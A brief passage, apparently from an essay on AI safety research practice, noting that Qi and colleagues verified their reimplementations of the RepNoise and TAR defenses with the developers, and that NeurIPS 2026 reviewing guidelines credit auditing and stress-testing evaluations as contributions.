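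Qi and colleagues partly worked this way when they checked their reimplementations with the developers of RepNoise and TAR. Researchers also have somewhat more reason to do such work now. NeurIPS (2026) lists auditing and stress-testing evaluations as a type of contribution in its reviewing guidelines for evaluation and dataset papers, and tells reviewers that originality does not require a new method.
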